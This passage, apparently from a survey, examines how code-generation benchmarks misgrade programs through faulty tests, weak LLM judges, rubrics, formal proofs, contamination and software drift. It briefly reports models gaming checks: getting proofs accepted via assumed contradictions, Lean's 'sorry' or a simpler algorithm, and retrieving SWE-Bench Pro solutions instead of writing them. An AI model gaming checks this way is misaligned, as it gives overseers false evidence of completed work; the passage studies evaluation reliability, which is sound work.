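Adding names to a description can also reveal how to solve the task. *Between Spoilers and Guesswork* (2026) suggests disclosing only names that connect the new code to the tests, because a test cannot reject a solution over a name the test never uses. On 131 SWE-Bench Pro tasks, this rule disclosed an average of 1.2 names per task, while a broader method modelled on the one the benchmark uses disclosed 17.2. GPT-5.6 Luna solved 69.5% of the tasks with the short lists and 70.2–72.5% with three kinds of longer list. The model made only one attempt per task, so these differences could be due to chance, but most of the extra names evidently helped little.

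Authors can change the tests instead. *Longtail-SWE* (2026) describes a task in which a program had to start accepting a second text format. The tests also checked that it converted text in the old format, which nobody had requested. After the authors removed that check, three solutions by a Claude Opus model passed. In another task the repaired tests were stricter, and a solution that had wrongly passed now failed.

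### Regrading failed solutions with looser tests

Aggarwal and Hu estimated how much SWE-bench Verified lowers scores by rejecting correct code. First, they gave two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, each task's description and tests. The researchers counted a task as overspecified only if both models judged that the tests would reject some reasonable correct solution. On tasks already known to be overspecified or good, this method caught 89% of the overspecified ones and wrongly flagged 4% of the good ones. These were fairly clear cases, so the method may be less accurate on borderline tasks.

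The two models flagged 117 of the 500 Verified tasks (23%) and 258 of the 731 SWE-Bench Pro tasks (35%). On Verified, the 30 highest-scoring systems solved an average of 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the others. In one flagged task, a date form crashes when someone enters an enormous year. The tests require the repaired code to return the text "0-0-0", which does not appear in the task description. The form already returns the submitted values for other invalid dates, and doing the same here would also stop the crash.

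The flagged tasks could have low scores because they are hard, so Aggarwal and Hu had Claude loosen only the tests' unstated requirements. They accepted a new test only if it still failed the unrepaired code, passed the reference solution and passed the solutions that had originally succeeded. They then regraded 2,186 solutions that had failed only the tests for the requested change, and 1,331 of them (61%) passed.

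Some of these solutions may still be wrong, because a looser test catches fewer mistakes. As a control, Aggarwal and Hu made Claude loosen the tests of 79 tasks that neither model had flagged. Of 417 solutions that had failed the original tests, 29% passed the looser ones. Most of those came from five tasks. In four of the five, the solutions that Aggarwal and Hu inspected had missed a related case that the original test was right to check.

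If every newly passing solution to a flagged task were correct, each system would gain 33 to 60 of the 500 tasks, or 7 to 12 percentage points, and 28 of the 30 systems would change rank. These figures are upper bounds. Claude was also both a judge and the editor of the tests, so the judging and editing were not independent.

The ranks also change partly because the systems' scores are so close. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) reports that the top two entries each solve 396 tasks and that six more are within 14 tasks of them. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (Dong, Zhan and Hu, 2026) found that correcting test errors reordered neighbouring systems in the top ten no more than deleting a random sixth of each system's passes did. The original order was unreliable, but correcting the tests may not make the order of such similar systems much more reliable.

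### When both kinds of error affect a score

False acceptances raise a score and false rejections lower it, so they can partly cancel. Let p now be the share of a model's programs that do what the queries ask, r the share of those correct programs that the grader rejects, and a the share of wrong programs that it accepts. Then:

**observed pass rate = p(1 − r) + (1 − p)a**

Suppose a model writes 1,000 programs, with p = 0.60, r = 0.05 and a = 0.10:

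| | Pass | Fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct programs | 570 | 30 | 600 |
| Wrong programs | 40 | 360 | 400 |
| **Total** | **610** | **390** | **1,000** |

The score is 61%, only one point from the true 60%, although 70 of the 1,000 grades (7%) are wrong.

The errors shrink the measured gap between two models. Rearranging the formula gives a + p(1 − r − a), so each extra point of ability raises the score by 1 − r − a, or 0.85 points here. A second model that is right 70% of the time scores 69.5%, and its true lead of 10 points shrinks to 8.5. To detect the smaller lead just as reliably, a benchmark would need roughly 1.4 times as many tasks (1/0.85²).

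Even for a single model, the errors cancel exactly only when pr = (1 − p)a, which means that p = a/(a + r). With these error rates, that happens when the model is right two-thirds of the time:

| Programs that are right | Observed score | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 27.0% | +7.0 points |
| 40% | 44.0% | +4.0 |
| 60% | 61.0% | +1.0 |
| 80% | 78.0% | −2.0 |
| 95% | 90.8% | −4.3 |
| 100% | 95.0% | −5.0 |

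This benchmark scores weak models higher than it should and strong models lower. As models improve, false rejections make up a larger share of their remaining failures. Even a perfect model could not score above 95%, and its developers might spend months trying to fix code that was already correct.

The formula also assumes that r and a are the same for every model. If a faulty test rejects every possible solution to a task, every model fails that task and their order hardly changes. But a test that accepts only one of several reasonable choices favours models that happen to make that choice. Suppose two models are both right 60% of the time and the grader accepts 10% of their wrong programs. If it rejects 2% of the first model's correct programs and 15% of the second's, they score 62.8% and 55.0%, a gap of about eight points that comes entirely from the grader. Grading errors can also cluster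 in a few categories, as they did with the undisclosed checks in QuantumBenchEval.

SWE-bench Verified probably accepts many wrong solutions and rejects many correct ones. Aggarwal and Hu's figures imply that the top 30 systems solved about 373 of the 500 tasks on average. They also report that the stronger tests from *SWE-ABS* rejected about 20% of these systems' passing solutions, which would be about 75 false acceptances per system. Their own regrading, which used looser tests, suggests up to 45 false rejections for a typical system. If there were 45, the average score would be only 30 tasks, or 6 points, too high, even though 120 of the 500 grades (24%) were wrong. The true number of wrong grades is probably lower, because the looser tests may accept some wrong solutions and the stronger ones may reject some correct ones.

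## What can be checked besides the final output?

A comparison of final outputs leaves out how the program reached its answer and what the query asked for. Benchmark authors can add checks that cover more:

| Check | What it observes | Main cost | Grading error it mainly reduces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intermediate states | Outputs or data at several points in the run | Specifying and recording those points | False acceptance |
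| Property checks | How the output changes when the input changes | Working out properties that always hold, and extra runs | False acceptance |
| Language model as judge | The query, the code and sometimes the outputs | A model call per program, and people to check the judge | False rejection, or false acceptance if it reviews passes |
| Rubric | Whether the code meets each item on a list | Writing the list, and a model call per program | False rejection |
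| Machine-checked proof | Every input that a formal statement covers | An expert's formal statement, and a proof for each program | False acceptance |

### Intermediate states

A program can go wrong partway through and still finish with the right output. This matters most for programs that run continuously, such as those on a programmable logic controller, the small computer that controls a machine or production line. The controller works in repeated *scans*, each time reading its inputs, running its program and updating its outputs.

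*Compilation Is Not Correctness* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) introduced CycleBench, a set of 301 tasks for such controllers with 684 input scenarios and 61,424 scans. The harness runs the model's program and the reference code with the same inputs, starting values and simulated clock, and compares every declared output after every scan. It ignores private variables, so a program can be structured differently from the reference.

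One task is to program a register that holds four bits and moves each along one place when a new bit enters. GPT-4o's program moved the bits in the wrong order, so the new bit overwrote all four. When the register held 1111 and a 0 came in, the program gave 0000 instead of 0111. Two scans later, a reset cleared the register, so the program's final output was correct despite the error.

To find out what less frequent checks would miss, Chen and colleagues went back to 1,505 attempts by five models. Comparing every scan had revealed 157 programs that ran but gave a wrong output at some point. They then compared only some of the recorded scans:

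| Scans compared | Failures missed, out of 157 | Apparent pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Every scan | 0 | 79.5% |
| Every 2nd | 11 (7.0%) | 80.3% |
| Every 5th | 34 (21.7%) | 81.8% |
| Every 10th | 47 (29.9%) | 82.7% |
| Final scan only | 98 (62.4%) | 86.0% |

The result also depends on where the sampling starts. Checking every fifth scan missed between 19 and 44 failures, depending on the starting point.

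CycleBench requires exact equality, so three of the 157 failures were numerical differences that the reviewers did not count as mistakes in the control logic. Comparing every scan still tests only the scenarios that the authors supply.

Most data-analysis queries specify only a final answer, so their intermediate results are a poor thing to check. For the orders query, one program may select the March rows first, while another lists each month's customers and then picks March. Both programs are correct, but they build different intermediate tables. A benchmark can fairly check only the states that the query specifies, such as the requested changes to a grid in PowerCodeBench. Even there, Wu and colleagues' automatic checks flagged more correct programs than wrong ones.

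### Properties of every right answer

Some facts about the right answer follow from the query alone. For example, if Ben places a second March order, the number of March customers must stay the same. The survey *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) explains that *metamorphic testing* checks relations like this between the outputs for related inputs. This method needs no expected output, so it can also expose a mistake in the reference code.

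Optimisation problems have many such properties. In *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models*, Li and Hai (2026) tested programs that describe a decision for a solver to work out, such as how to meet demand at the lowest cost. Each number in the problem has a role, such as a capacity, a requirement or a unit cost, and the role determines how the best achievable result must respond when the number changes. More capacity can never make the best plan worse. If every requirement falls to zero, the cost should also fall to zero. Swapping all the numbers for two interchangeable products should leave the best result unchanged.

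These tests flagged none of the correct programs. An earlier method, which flags a program if a large change in one number moves the result by less than 5%, flagged 54.9% of them. It wrongly flags correct programs because extra capacity doesn't change the result when there is already enough.

Li and Hai deliberately introduced errors, and their tests detected 56.1% of the main kinds. The tests also detected 40.4% of the faulty programs that gave the correct result, which comparing outputs could not have caught. A full check takes about 25 solver runs of a few milliseconds each.

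Some errors still go undetected. A missing limit has no effect if no tested value reaches it. If a program reads cents as dollars, its result still moves in the right direction, so swapping in a comparable product may be the only way to reveal the error.

The tests also depend on correct labels for the numbers' roles. In tests where a language model extracted the roles from the text, Li and Hai examined every flagged program that produced the right value. They traced only 23.2% of these flags to real defects in the program's structure. An extra consistency check removed most of the false alarms caused by faulty extraction.

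### Language models as judges

A language model can read the query and the program and judge whether the program fulfils the query. This judge can accept a correct answer in an unexpected form, but it can also accept a program that cannot run.

Fetanat (2026), in *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score*, repeated an evaluation of three versions of a small Qwen model on 421 HumanEval and MBPP problems: the original, one trained further with rewards from tests, and one trained further with rewards from a judge. The share of the judge-trained model's answers that were empty or invalid Python rose from 0.42% in the first run to 66.90% in the second. The test-trained model's share rose almost as much, to 63.04%, while the original model's stayed at about 0.4%. Nearly all the faults were extra or mismatched closing brackets, as in `for i in range(1, len(numbers))):`.

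When the judge, a larger Qwen model, did the grading, the judge-trained model's pass@32 fell only from 96.67% to 93.95% after the change. In the second run, the judge accepted 60.56% of this model's invalid answers, even though it had a reference solution to compare them with.

Allowing many attempts helped to hide the damage. With one attempt, the judge scored the original model 16 points higher than the judge-trained one. With 128 attempts, the gap was less than a point:

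| Grading method, 128 attempts | Original model | Judge-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | 97.15% | 96.44% |
| Judge and Python syntax check | 97.15% | 66.51% |
| Tests | 44.18% | 28.27% |

The MBPP prompts omit the function names, which explains part of the gap between the judge and the tests. When Fetanat supplied the names in a separate run, the original model's MBPP score with 128 attempts rose from 12.45% to 79.38%. The missing names do not explain answers that Python cannot parse.

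Fetanat recommends reporting the share of answers that parse next to any judged score, because a syntax check takes almost no effort and would have revealed the problem at once. The study does not show that training with a judge damages code. It describes a single incident with an older judge, both trained models came from the same release process, and missing records prevented Fetanat from finding the cause.

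Judges have done better at deciding whether SQL is right. In *AgentNLQ* (2026), a judge agreed with a human reviewer on 104 of 106 programs for BIRD's financial database and 127 of 129 for its football database. The judge rejected no correct programs and accepted four of the 78 wrong ones. Only one person reviewed each set, so these figures don't measure how often two people would agree.

Zeng and colleagues had GPT-4 judge whether a model's SQL was equivalent to the reference SQL. On real business queries labelled by people, 95% of the pairs it called equivalent were equivalent, and it recognised 89% of all equivalent pairs. Zeng and colleagues later changed the instructions and added a step that rewrites nested SQL. On 160 artificial pairs, this raised the share of equivalent pairs it recognised from 61.25% to 95%, but lowered the share of non-equivalent pairs it recognised from 90% to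 83.75%. The new version would therefore reject fewer correct queries and accept more wrong ones.

The choice of judge matters a great deal. Liu, Wu and Fang (2026), in *Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline*, compared several judges with human labels using *Cohen's kappa*, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance:

| Judge | 200 random items | 234 items, mostly ones that GPT-4o-mini had flagged |
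|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, the judge in use | 0.42 | 0.04 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.94 | 0.72 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.93 | 0.71 |

As a judge, GPT-4o-mini often added requirements that were not in the request. For example, one column contained the grade codes A to E and z, all valid. When E or z appeared in the results, the judge rejected the SQL for including invalid grades, although the request did not exclude them. Hiding the results from the judge raised its kappa on the harder items from 0.04 to 0.37, but it then missed 60% of the wrong programs.

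Adding this weak judge to a stronger one reduced agreement with people. Three stronger judges worked better together. When the team kept only their unanimous verdicts and left the other 10.3% of items to people, kappa on the remaining harder items was 0.79.

Judges can also be used alongside output matching. In *An Iterative LangGraph Agent for Text-to-SQL* (2026), 73.5% of 3,840 responses matched the expected output. A judge then reviewed the responses that ran but did not match, which raised the score to 85.5%. Such a review can correct false rejections, but nobody audited the judge's decisions, so some of the 12-point gain could come from wrong programs. The reviewed responses contained only 148 distinct pairs of model SQL and reference SQL, few enough for a person to check them all.

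A judge's verdict is more convincing if it comes with a test that anyone can run. In *TestJack*, a language model looks for requirements that a passing solution may have missed and writes tests for them. The reference solution must pass each test. If the solution being checked fails, a second model checks that the prompt really requires the tested behaviour. Across five software benchmarks, this process rejected 1,545 of the 4,487 solutions (34.4%) that had originally passed. The reported costs imply about $9 per solution on three of the benchmarks. A cheaper version, which reuses tests across solutions to the same task, found 72.4% of the failures found by the full process for 15.4% of the cost, but the full process confirmed only 49.2% of the cheaper version's rejections.

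### Written rubrics

A rubric divides the judgement into yes-or-no criteria. For the orders query, the criteria could be whether the program selects only March orders, counts each customer once and returns one number.

*Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* applies this method to SWE-bench Verified. An agent studies the software project before the change and typically writes about ten criteria, with weights from 1 to 3. It knows the length of the reference solution but not its content. A second model reads the proposed change, without running it, and marks each criterion. If sᵢ is 1 when the change meets criterion i and 0 otherwise, and wᵢ is the weight, then:

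**score = Σ wᵢsᵢ / Σ wᵢ**

A rubric costs about $0.25 and each judgement about half a cent, with no need to set up the project's software.

The evaluation covered 7,291 solutions by 15 systems. On tasks with both passing and failing solutions, a random passing solution had an 82.6% chance of scoring higher on the rubric than a random failing one, counting a tie as half. Ranking the systems by the average rubric score of their failing solutions gave almost the same order as ranking them by test results, with a Spearman correlation of 0.968.

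Rubric scores for single solutions are less dependable. Among failing solutions, 17.9% scored at least as high as the average passing one, and 7.8% of passing solutions scored no higher than the average failing one. Sometimes the tests were at fault, as in the date-form task, where nine failing solutions received a perfect rubric score but the tests required the undisclosed text "0-0-0". But another solution scored 0.943 even though a malformed line stopped it from loading. In a third task, four solutions made effectively the same change, yet three scored 0.76 and one scored 0.24. Writing a new rubric for the same task changed a solution's score by about 0.11 on average. Rubrics are therefore better for comparing systems, or for finding what a solution lacks, than for deciding whether a single program passes.

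### Machine-checked proof

Tests cover chosen inputs, and SpotIt's search covers small databases. A proof can cover every input. It starts from a *formal specification*, a mathematical statement of what the program must return. For the orders query, this could be:

**result = the number of elements in {c : some row has customer c and month March}**

The model writes a program and a proof that the program always meets the specification. Software then checks the proof, so a wrong program cannot pass just by giving the right output on the test data.

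*ALGOVERI* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 77 textbook algorithms with matching specifications in Dafny, Verus and Lean. Dafny and Verus leave much of the proof to an automatic solver, while Lean requires more explicit steps. Gemini 3 Flash could revise its work after error messages for up to 15 rounds, and GPT-5.3 Codex for up to eight. A language-model judge then checked whether each accepted program used the requested algorithm.

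| Language | Gemini 3 Flash: proof accepted | Also passed the judge | GPT-5.3 Codex: proof accepted | Also passed the judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 55.8% | 40.3% | 49.4% | 42.9% |
| Verus | 26.0% | 24.7% | 14.3% | 11.7% |
| Lean | 9.1% | 7.8% | 23.4% | 11.7% |

The checker will reject a sorting program that works on every list if the model cannot prove that each step keeps the finished part in order. The algorithms were the same in all three languages, so the differences between the rows come largely from the languages and their proofs. Gemini kept making syntax and type errors in Verus. In Lean, it often cited theorems that do not exist, or found real ones and could not apply them. Zhao and colleagues do not report how many rejected programs were correct. Newer models should have fewer correct programs rejected for lack of a proof, but they are still being tested on proof writing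 as well as programming.

Models also got proofs accepted without doing the task. Some made the checker assume a contradiction, from which anything follows, or used `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. A harness can ban such commands. Others proved a simpler algorithm correct instead of the one requested, which is harder to prevent because the simpler program meets the specification.

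A proof shows only that a program meets the formal specification, which may misstate the task. If the orders specification mistakenly defined the answer as "the number of March rows", a model could prove that the incorrect program, which counts orders, meets it, and no valid proof could exist for the correct program, which counts customers. That one mistake would cause both false acceptance and false rejection, just as a mistake in the reference code does.

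A specification can also accept wrong programs because it omits a requirement. If a sorting specification requires only that the output be in order, a program can return 1, 2, 3 for every list. For some of their hardest tasks, Zhao and colleagues showed that removing any clause would allow unintended behaviour, so every clause is needed, but others could still be missing. They relied mainly on experts to write and review the specifications, and they cite a report by the company Harmonic of errors in 10% of Verina, another benchmark of verified code.

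### A combined check for the orders query

Suppose a team is grading many programs for the original query, "How many customers ordered in March?" The harness runs each program on the four-row table and on the six-row table with extra March orders from Ana and Dee. The expected outputs are 2 and 3. When the harness adds a March order from Cho, who had ordered only in April, to the six-row table and reruns the program, the count must rise by exactly one.

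| What the program does | Four rows | Six rows | With Cho's March order | Automatic grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts different customers in the March rows | 2 | 3 | 4 | Pass |
| Counts the March rows | 2 | 4 | 5 | Fail |
| Keeps each customer's first row, then counts the March rows | 2 | 3 | 3 | Fail |
| Lists different March customers but stops after ten, then counts them | 2 | 3 | 4 | Pass, wrongly |
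| Counts correctly but adds a label | "2 customers" | "3 customers" | "4 customers" | Fail, wrongly |

The third program matches both stored outputs because everyone in both tables who ordered in March has a March order as their first row. Cho's first row is from April, so the program misses the new order. If the reference code had the same fault, the expected outputs would still be 2 and 3, and only the property check would expose it. The team should run that check on the reference code too.

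A person has to find the last two errors. Say that 600 of 1,000 programs pass and 400 fail. A reviewer reads 50 random passes and 50 random failures, with the query and the data but without the grades. If three of the passes are wrong and five of the failures are right, the estimated number of correct programs is:

**600 × 47/50 + 400 × 5/50 = 564 + 40 = 604**

The estimate of 60.4% is close to the score of 60.0% because about 36 false acceptances and 40 false rejections nearly cancel. The sample is small, so the share of wrong programs among the passes could be from about 2% to 16%. Even if the reviewer had found no wrong programs among the 50 passes, the share could be as high as 7%.

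The team can also use the reviewer's findings to fix the comparator. If the five wrongly failed programs all added a label to their output, the team can change the comparator to accept the label and regrade all 400 failures from their saved outputs.

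## How long does a fixed set of tuples remain a fair test?

A benchmark that is sound when it is released can give misleading scores a year later, even if nobody edits it. New models may have trained on its answers (*contamination*) or may look them up during the test. Models may also improve until most of their remaining failures are on faulty tuples. A new library version or new data may also produce an output that differs from the stored one.

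### Answers in the training data

The 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from public software projects, so the original repairs are public too. In its February 2026 post on the benchmark, OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one task, from the web framework Django, the tests require a parameter named `edit_only` that the description does not explicitly specify. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1.

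OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about every task. GPT-5 had the task's ID, description, reference solution and tests, and 15 turns in which to try different prompts. A judge model rated how much each reply revealed, and another checked that GPT-5 had not given too much away. All three models reproduced material from some tasks. The post gives one example for each:

| Model | What the prompt contained | What the model reproduced |
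|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | The task ID and part of a sentence from the description | The exact code change |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | The task ID and the subject of the change | The file and method names, the four changed lines and a code comment, word for word |
| Gemini 3 Flash | The task ID | Details of the description and the code change, including line numbers |

This is strong evidence that the models had seen these tasks or their fixes, but weaker evidence about scores, because OpenAI does not estimate how many points the exposure added. On SWE-Bench Pro, the same procedure found fewer and milder cases, and no model reproduced a complete solution word for word.

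The review *Vibe Coding* (2026) treats the gap between results on Verified and Pro as a sign of inflated scores. Claude Fable 5, for example, scored 95.0% on Verified and 80.0% on Pro. But Pro's tasks are longer and many are faulty, so contamination may explain only part of the gap.

### Dated tasks

Publication dates make the effect easier to measure. *LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2025) collected 612 problems from programming contests held between May 2023 and August 2024, and recorded the date of each. A fair score uses only problems published after the model's *training cutoff*, the date its training data ends. If the developer has not published a cutoff, the model's release date takes its place.

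On problems from the contest site LeetCode, the pass rate of a DeepSeek model with 33 billion parameters fell from about 60% for problems published in May 2023 to almost zero for those published in September, the month DeepSeek was released. Codestral, a model from Mistral, scored 36.5% on problems published up to January 2024 and 28.3% on later ones. GPT-4-Turbo's scores varied little over the same months, which suggests that the declines were not simply due to harder problems. Scores on a second site, AtCoder, were also fairly stable for all models, so whether a model had seen the problems in training seems to have depended on which site they came from.

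Jain and colleagues also found models that did well on HumanEval but poorly on new problems. A small DeepSeek model scored 60% on the EvalPlus version of HumanEval and 26% on the easy LiveCodeBench problems. Its training data may have included many similar exercises but not the HumanEval answers.

Scores do not always change sharply at a model's training cutoff. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) reanalysed LiveCodeBench scores and estimated an effect of 5.1 percentage points for DeepSeek-V3-0324, with an interval from −1.3 to 11.5. The clearest differences appeared around April and May 2024, before the model's July cutoff. Solutions from that spring may have spread more widely than later ones, but the study does not claim to have detected contamination.

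Newer models have fewer test problems published after their training cutoff, which makes their scores less precise. Contest problems are also a narrow sample of programming. A data-analysis benchmark would need its own supply of new queries, and somebody would have to check the reference code for each.

### Answers found during the test

A recent cutoff does not help if a model can search the web while it works. DatalogBench's sources and their reference programs are public, so Li and colleagues ran coding agents in a container that could connect only to the model provider. They confirmed that the container could not open a public web address and did not contain the reference programs.

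Models passed some SWE-Bench Pro tasks by retrieving solutions instead of writing them, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

When a test allows web access, researchers can inspect the record of each run. *The Endless Exam* (2026), a benchmark of mathematical constructions, let models search the web. The benchmark's materials were online when Claude Opus 5.5 took the test, but not when GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Luna did. An audit of Claude's recorded interactions found no evidence that it had accessed them directly, but such an audit could miss an answer that the model read on another page.

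### Scores at the ceiling

Several sets of short, self-contained tasks can no longer separate the best models. *Vibe Coding* reports that frontier models score 95% or above on both HumanEval and MBPP, and attributes most of the remaining errors to noise in the datasets. On CodeAssay, the best of the seven models that Siddeeq and colleagues tested scored 98.9% after at most one repair. In *Agent-based code generation for the Gammapy framework* (2025), o3 and GPT-5 also passed all the smaller tasks in a set on analysing gamma-ray observations.

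Sets that require less familiar libraries or languages leave more room for scores to rise. *Vibe Coding* reports that frontier models score around 60% on BigCodeBench. On DatalogBench, the best model reached 75.7% with a single reply, and the better of two coding agents reached 86.8%. But a score well below 100% doesn't prove that there is room for better models to score higher. SciCode's original scores, for example, were low largely because of faulty tests and incomplete prompts.

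Tuples that reject every correct program also limit the score a model can get by answering every query correctly. A model can exceed that limit only by matching expected outputs that do not follow from the queries, which it might do by guessing the benchmark's conventions or reproducing memorized answers.

SWE-bench Verified may have reached this point. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) reports that by September 2026 the top score in tests by the company vals.ai was 97.00%, which means the model failed 15 of the 500 tasks. OpenAI's February audit had found serious faults in 82 of the tasks, so the model must have passed at least 67 of those 82. The score alone doesn't show whether many of the faults were less serious than the audit suggested or the model knew or guessed requirements that the descriptions omit.

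The third-placed model scored 96.20%, four tasks behind the leader. Even if the leader had solved every task that the third-placed model solved, plus four more, McNemar's test would give a p-value of 0.125. Vals.ai has archived the benchmark as saturated.

A replacement may not remain a fair test for long. OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a successor to Verified, but it reports that the best pass rate on the public part of SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

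Researchers can still learn a little from a saturated set by looking at how models solve its tasks. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) had a language model compare records of correct solutions in pairs, then used the comparisons to predict how well newer models would do on harder tasks. The prediction error was about a fifth of the error from assuming that every new model was as able as the average older one. However, judgements calibrated on models from late 2024 underestimated the first reasoning models of early 2025, so the method can fail when models change sharply.

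### Changes in software and data

A library upgrade can change an output without causing an error, for instance by changing a default setting. *Reconstructing Subnational Labor Indicators in Colombia* (2025) measured this effect on a real analysis. Rerunning the analysis with the original software gave identical files. The latest numerical libraries changed the estimates by at most 0.01 people, which any sensible tolerance would allow. A later minor release of one machine-learning library changed some population estimates by up to 38,900 people. A benchmark that had stored the original estimates could have failed a correct program running on the newer release.

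Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *Benchmarks as Software* that 12 of the 89 command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark for AI agents, had drifted after release because packages, web content or other outside resources had changed. Drift can raise scores as well as lower them. On one task, a broken installation left the grader without the correct answer, so it accepted outputs it should have rejected. After the repair, the average pass rate fell from 53.3% to 36.7%.

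Buchanan and colleagues recommend rerunning the reference solutions, because cheaper AI auditors often disagreed about which tasks had drifted. A rerun can still miss a change to a function that another correct program uses but the reference solution doesn't.

Storing the data and fixing the library versions prevents much of this. But a model may then write code for a newer version and fail, so the query should name the version. Benchmarks can also grade code under more than one version. *Beyond Repository Boundaries* (2026) selects BigCodeBench tasks that are sensitive to library versions and runs them in an older and a newer environment.

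If benchmark authors do not record library versions, each user has to repair the benchmark alone. *Benchmark of Benchmarks* (2026) describes two evaluators who hit the same incompatibility with OpenAI's Python library in safety benchmarks. One rewrote the outdated calls, and the other added code that imitated the old library. Both fixes got the code running, but the resulting scores may not be comparable.

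Wu and colleagues can regenerate PowerCodeBench for a new library version, which keeps the stored outputs current but would also copy any bug in that version into them. An independent solver can check the outputs. In *An Agentic Framework for Automated Power System Studies and Grid Connection Assessment* (2026), one reproduced the published answers to all 352 PowerCodeBench items in the study, though for 156 of them the researchers first had to restore a quantity or choice that the query had left out.

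### Hiding or disguising the tasks

Keeping the tuples private is the most direct protection against contamination. OpenAI favours new benchmarks with privately written tasks. For public sets, it suggests password protection and *canary strings*, distinctive pieces of text that help developers find benchmark files and remove them from training data. Canary strings work only if developers look for them and people who copy the tasks also copy the strings.

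Keeping the tuples private also prevents outside researchers from checking them for mistakes. Outside researchers found many of the errors in BIRD and SciCode, and they needed the queries and expected outputs to do so. Even with a private set, testing a model through its developer's online service sends the queries to that developer.

*Tencent WorkBuddy Bench* (2026) publishes everything, including tests and reference solutions, and plans to replace the tasks periodically. It turns real code changes and business scenarios into informal requests, so that searching for the wording does not lead to the original discussion. The paper acknowledges that a model may already have seen the original code, and that later models may train on the release.

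Authors can also rename and regenerate the inputs. In the orders tuple, they could call the table `purchases` and the column `buyer`, and change the rows so that the answer is 3. A model that had memorised the old SQL or the number 2 would fail. A model that remembered that the solution counts distinct names would still have an advantage, though remembering this is hard to distinguish from knowing how to program.

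Li and colleagues did this for DatalogBench and tried to measure how much exposure to the public sources still helped models. The sources had published solutions in Datalog for 109 tasks and in a different language, Gödel, for the other 27. If models were recalling Datalog text, they should have done worse on the 27, but they scored 59.1% on those and 56.5% on the rest. The interval for the difference runs from −10.9 to 15.4 points, and the two groups cover different subjects, so a substantial effect in either direction remains possible.

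They also searched 10,608 generated programs for names that appeared in the original sources but not in the prompt. Of 1,831 matches, 638 were names that the benchmark's annotators had independently chosen for the same task. Many others were obvious choices, such as "Reach" for a task about reachability. The search cannot detect when a model copies a published program's structure but changes the names.

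Text comparison has a similar blind spot. Siddeeq and colleagues compared every CodeAssay task with 1,138 HumanEval and MBPP tasks, using a standard Python measure:

**similarity = 2M / T**

The similarity score compares the number of characters in matching runs (M) with the total number of characters in both texts (T). The threshold was set at 0.70 in advance. The highest similarity was 0.48 for descriptions and 0.64 for reference solutions, so the comparison showed no sign of copying from those two sets.

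The measure compares wording, though. "How many customers ordered in March?" and the same question about April have a similarity of about 0.9 but can have different answers. "Count the people who bought something in the third month" would score well below the threshold against the March question, although both ask for the same number. The check also doesn't detect copying from other sources or show what a model has trained on.

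### Comparing scores across versions

Replacing tuples makes old and new scores hard to compare. If one model scored 80% last year and another scores 75% on this year's tuples, the second may be weaker, or the new tuples may be harder. The Decoder reports that the company Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-Bench Pro with DeepSWE in its index of coding agents. The change raised the score of OpenAI's Codex agent with GPT-5.5 from 65 to 76 points, which put it ahead of Claude Code with Opus 4.8.

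Numbered releases at least make such changes visible. The policy in *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026), a benchmark for detecting harmful add-ons to AI agents, is to issue a new release when a label is corrected and to keep earlier results tied to an unchanged copy of the old one. *MAS-OPD* (2026) explains that LiveCodeBench also has separate releases, such as v6, each covering a fixed set of problems. A release should also fix the time limit. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher with one harness than with another, but most of the gap disappeared when both had more time.

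To link two releases, researchers can run the same models on both. Buchanan and colleagues repaired 28 Terminal-Bench tasks for version 2.1 and tested 19 agents on the old and new versions. The rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.958, but individual scores shifted by up to 12 points and some agents moved three places. The line that best fits the results is:

**new score = 2.1 + 1.04 × old score**

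An agent that scored 60% on the old version would therefore score about 64.5% on the new one. But Claude Code with Opus 4.6 scored more than 7 points above the formula's prediction, so the formula can't replace a rerun when two agents have close scores.

If too few models have taken both versions, *item response theory* can link them through shared tasks. It estimates an ability θ for each model and a difficulty b for each task. In its simplest form:

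**chance of passing = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))**

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of passing, and one that is a unit more able has a 73% chance. If the shared tasks keep the same difficulty, models from different years can be placed on one scale. Contamination breaks this assumption. When newer models have seen the shared tasks, those tasks become easier for them, which inflates their estimated ability.

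If only the comparator, expected outputs or test inputs have changed, researchers can regrade saved programs, as Siddeeq and colleagues did. But for a new or reworded query, they need a new answer from the old model, which may no longer be available. Li and colleagues note that others can reproduce their DatalogBench outputs only while providers still offer the same model versions.
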